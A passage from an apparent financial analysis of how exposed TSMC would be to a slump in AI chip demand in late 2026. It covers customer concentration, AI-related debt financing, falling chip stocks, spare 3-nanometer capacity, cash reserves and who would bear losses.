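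TSMC avoided a mistake in Kaohsiung by putting a planned 7-nanometer fab on hold when demand weakened. It later decided to make 2-nanometer chips there instead. TSMC can still change a fab's node before installing equipment, as it did with the second Kumamoto fab in 2026.

An AI slump would share several features with that downturn. TSMC began its 2021 expansion during a shortage, after customers told it that demand would last for years, and it describes AI demand in similar terms today. It also still has fixed costs and long construction times.

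In 2022, millions of consumers decided independently to keep their old phones and PCs for longer, whereas a handful of cloud companies now decide how many AI data centers to build. TSMC can ask these companies about their plans and inspect their construction sites, which gives it earlier warning than it had then. But if just one of them changed its plans, TSMC could lose a large number of orders at once.

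After 2022, AI companies bought more 5-nanometer wafers just as phone and PC makers bought fewer chips, and TSMC's revenue rose by 30 percent in 2024. If AI demand slumped, TSMC would have no comparable market to replace it. If revenue from high-performance computing fell by a fifth from its third-quarter 2026 level, phone revenue would have to grow by 65 percent to make up for it.

### Why investors were worried in late 2026

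TSMC's financial report does not name its largest customers. According to a Taiwan News article reposted on SemiWiki, "client A" accounted for NT$726.9 billion of revenue in 2025 and "client B" for about NT$645 billion. Client A is almost certainly Nvidia, because Jensen Huang had said that Nvidia was now TSMC's top customer. Client B is presumably Apple. TSMC (2026) reported total revenue of NT$3,809 billion for the year, so their combined share was 36 percent. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* cites a projection that their share will reach 40 percent.

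Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 12 to 19 percent in 2025, and its increased spending accounted for about two fifths of TSMC's total growth that year.

On the July call, Arete Research analyst Jim Fontanelli said TSMC seemed to depend more on its five largest customers than ever before. Wei replied that he was not concerned because many new companies were entering the AI industry. TSMC's annual report for 2025 says a diverse customer base smooths fluctuations in demand. This holds when customers sell to different markets, but Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD all sell AI chips to the same few cloud companies, so a cut in data center spending could reduce orders from all three at once.

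Cloud companies increasingly borrow to build data centers. The Bank of England estimated that they would issue over $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. The committee also said it was uncertain how fast companies would build data centers and how much they would earn from them. It did not predict a collapse, and it noted that AI investment had supported global growth and that recent market swings had spread little between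 markets.

Orders for TSMC's wafers could fall even if people kept using more AI. If borrowing becomes more expensive, a cloud company may postpone a data center, which delays its need for accelerators.

**Share prices.** Chip stocks in Asia were falling sharply when TSMC presented its results on October 15. iNews24 attributed this to calls for slower AI development, doubts about returns and financing, and fear of higher interest rates. TSMC's shares fell too (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*). The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

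A lower share price does not reduce TSMC's orders, and the company pays for its fabs mostly from its own cash flow. The fall matters more for AI companies that need to raise money from investors. It also shows that investors had become less confident about future demand, though they were already uneasy about TSMC's spending. *TSMC postQ*, an S&P Global analysis by Qasim and Tyagi (2026), reported that the shares also fell after the July results and that analysts lowered their forecasts of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending.

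### How much protection TSMC has

TSMC said in October that it had seen no sign of slowing demand. This is good evidence about current orders but weaker evidence about demand in 2028. During a shortage, a customer that cuts its order may lose its place in line, so customers have a reason to keep ordering until chips are easy to get.

The shortage itself is the best protection against weaker demand. The next table starts from demand of 195,000 to 225,000 wafers a month, the range implied by the analysts' July assumption. The last row adds the three fabs announced in April, at 25,000 wafers a month each.

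| 3-nanometer capacity per month | Change in demand needed to match it, from 195,000 | Change needed, from 225,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | −23% | −33% |
| 180,000 | −8% | −20% |
| 255,000 | +31% | +13% |

At a capacity of 150,000 wafers a month, demand could fall by almost a quarter before machines stood idle, even under the lower assumption. Demand would have to keep growing to fill the new fabs as well.

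TSMC can also move work and equipment between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. This helps when it has misjudged which node customers want, but much less if AI demand falls overall, because AI chips use both the 5- and 3-nanometer nodes. Moving equipment to 2 nanometers is harder, and demand there also depends partly on AI.

Delaying new fabs would save more money. TSMC has not committed to a schedule for the latest $100 billion in Arizona or to a three-year budget, and it can leave finished buildings empty until demand returns. But spending falls slowly once a company has ordered equipment. After the 2022 peak, TSMC's capex fell 18 percent over two years, while its wafer shipments fell 22 percent in one year. Delays in Arizona could also cause trouble with the US government.

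TSMC has plenty of money to get through a downturn. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, twice its capital budget for 2026. In the third quarter it generated NT$920 billion from operations and spent NT$443 billion on capex and NT$156 billion on dividends. Operating cash flow could have been about a third lower and still covered capex and dividends.

### Who would bear the loss

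TSMC owns the fabs, so the cost of idle machines would fall on its shareholders first. Customers might share it if they had paid in advance or promised to buy a minimum number of wafers, but TSMC does not publish such terms.

Unfinished wafers are a smaller risk. At 180,000 starts a month and a cycle time of four months, TSMC would have 720,000 of them in its fabs. If they were half finished on average, TSMC would have spent about $2.9 billion on them, at the $8,000 per wafer assumed earlier. TSMC could not sell a wafer with Nvidia's design to AMD, so either the customer that ordered it would pay for it or TSMC would write it off.

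TSMC has little direct exposure to its customers' debts. Wei said in July that it does not finance or invest in its customers' customers, unlike some chip designers. Its main credit risk is customers' unpaid bills, which equaled 28 days of sales, or roughly $14 billion, in the third quarter.

Chip designers would be left with accelerators they could not sell and any investments they had made in their customers. Cloud companies would still have to pay for many of the buildings and chips they had committed to. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Bank's estimate that their total exposure is just over $4 trillion, counting debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. They would not lose most of that in a downturn, and it covers far more than chips. If a borrower could not pay, its bondholders and other lenders would take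 part of the loss.

Equipment makers could lose sales early, because TSMC can postpone deliveries of new machines more easily than it can find work for those it already owns.
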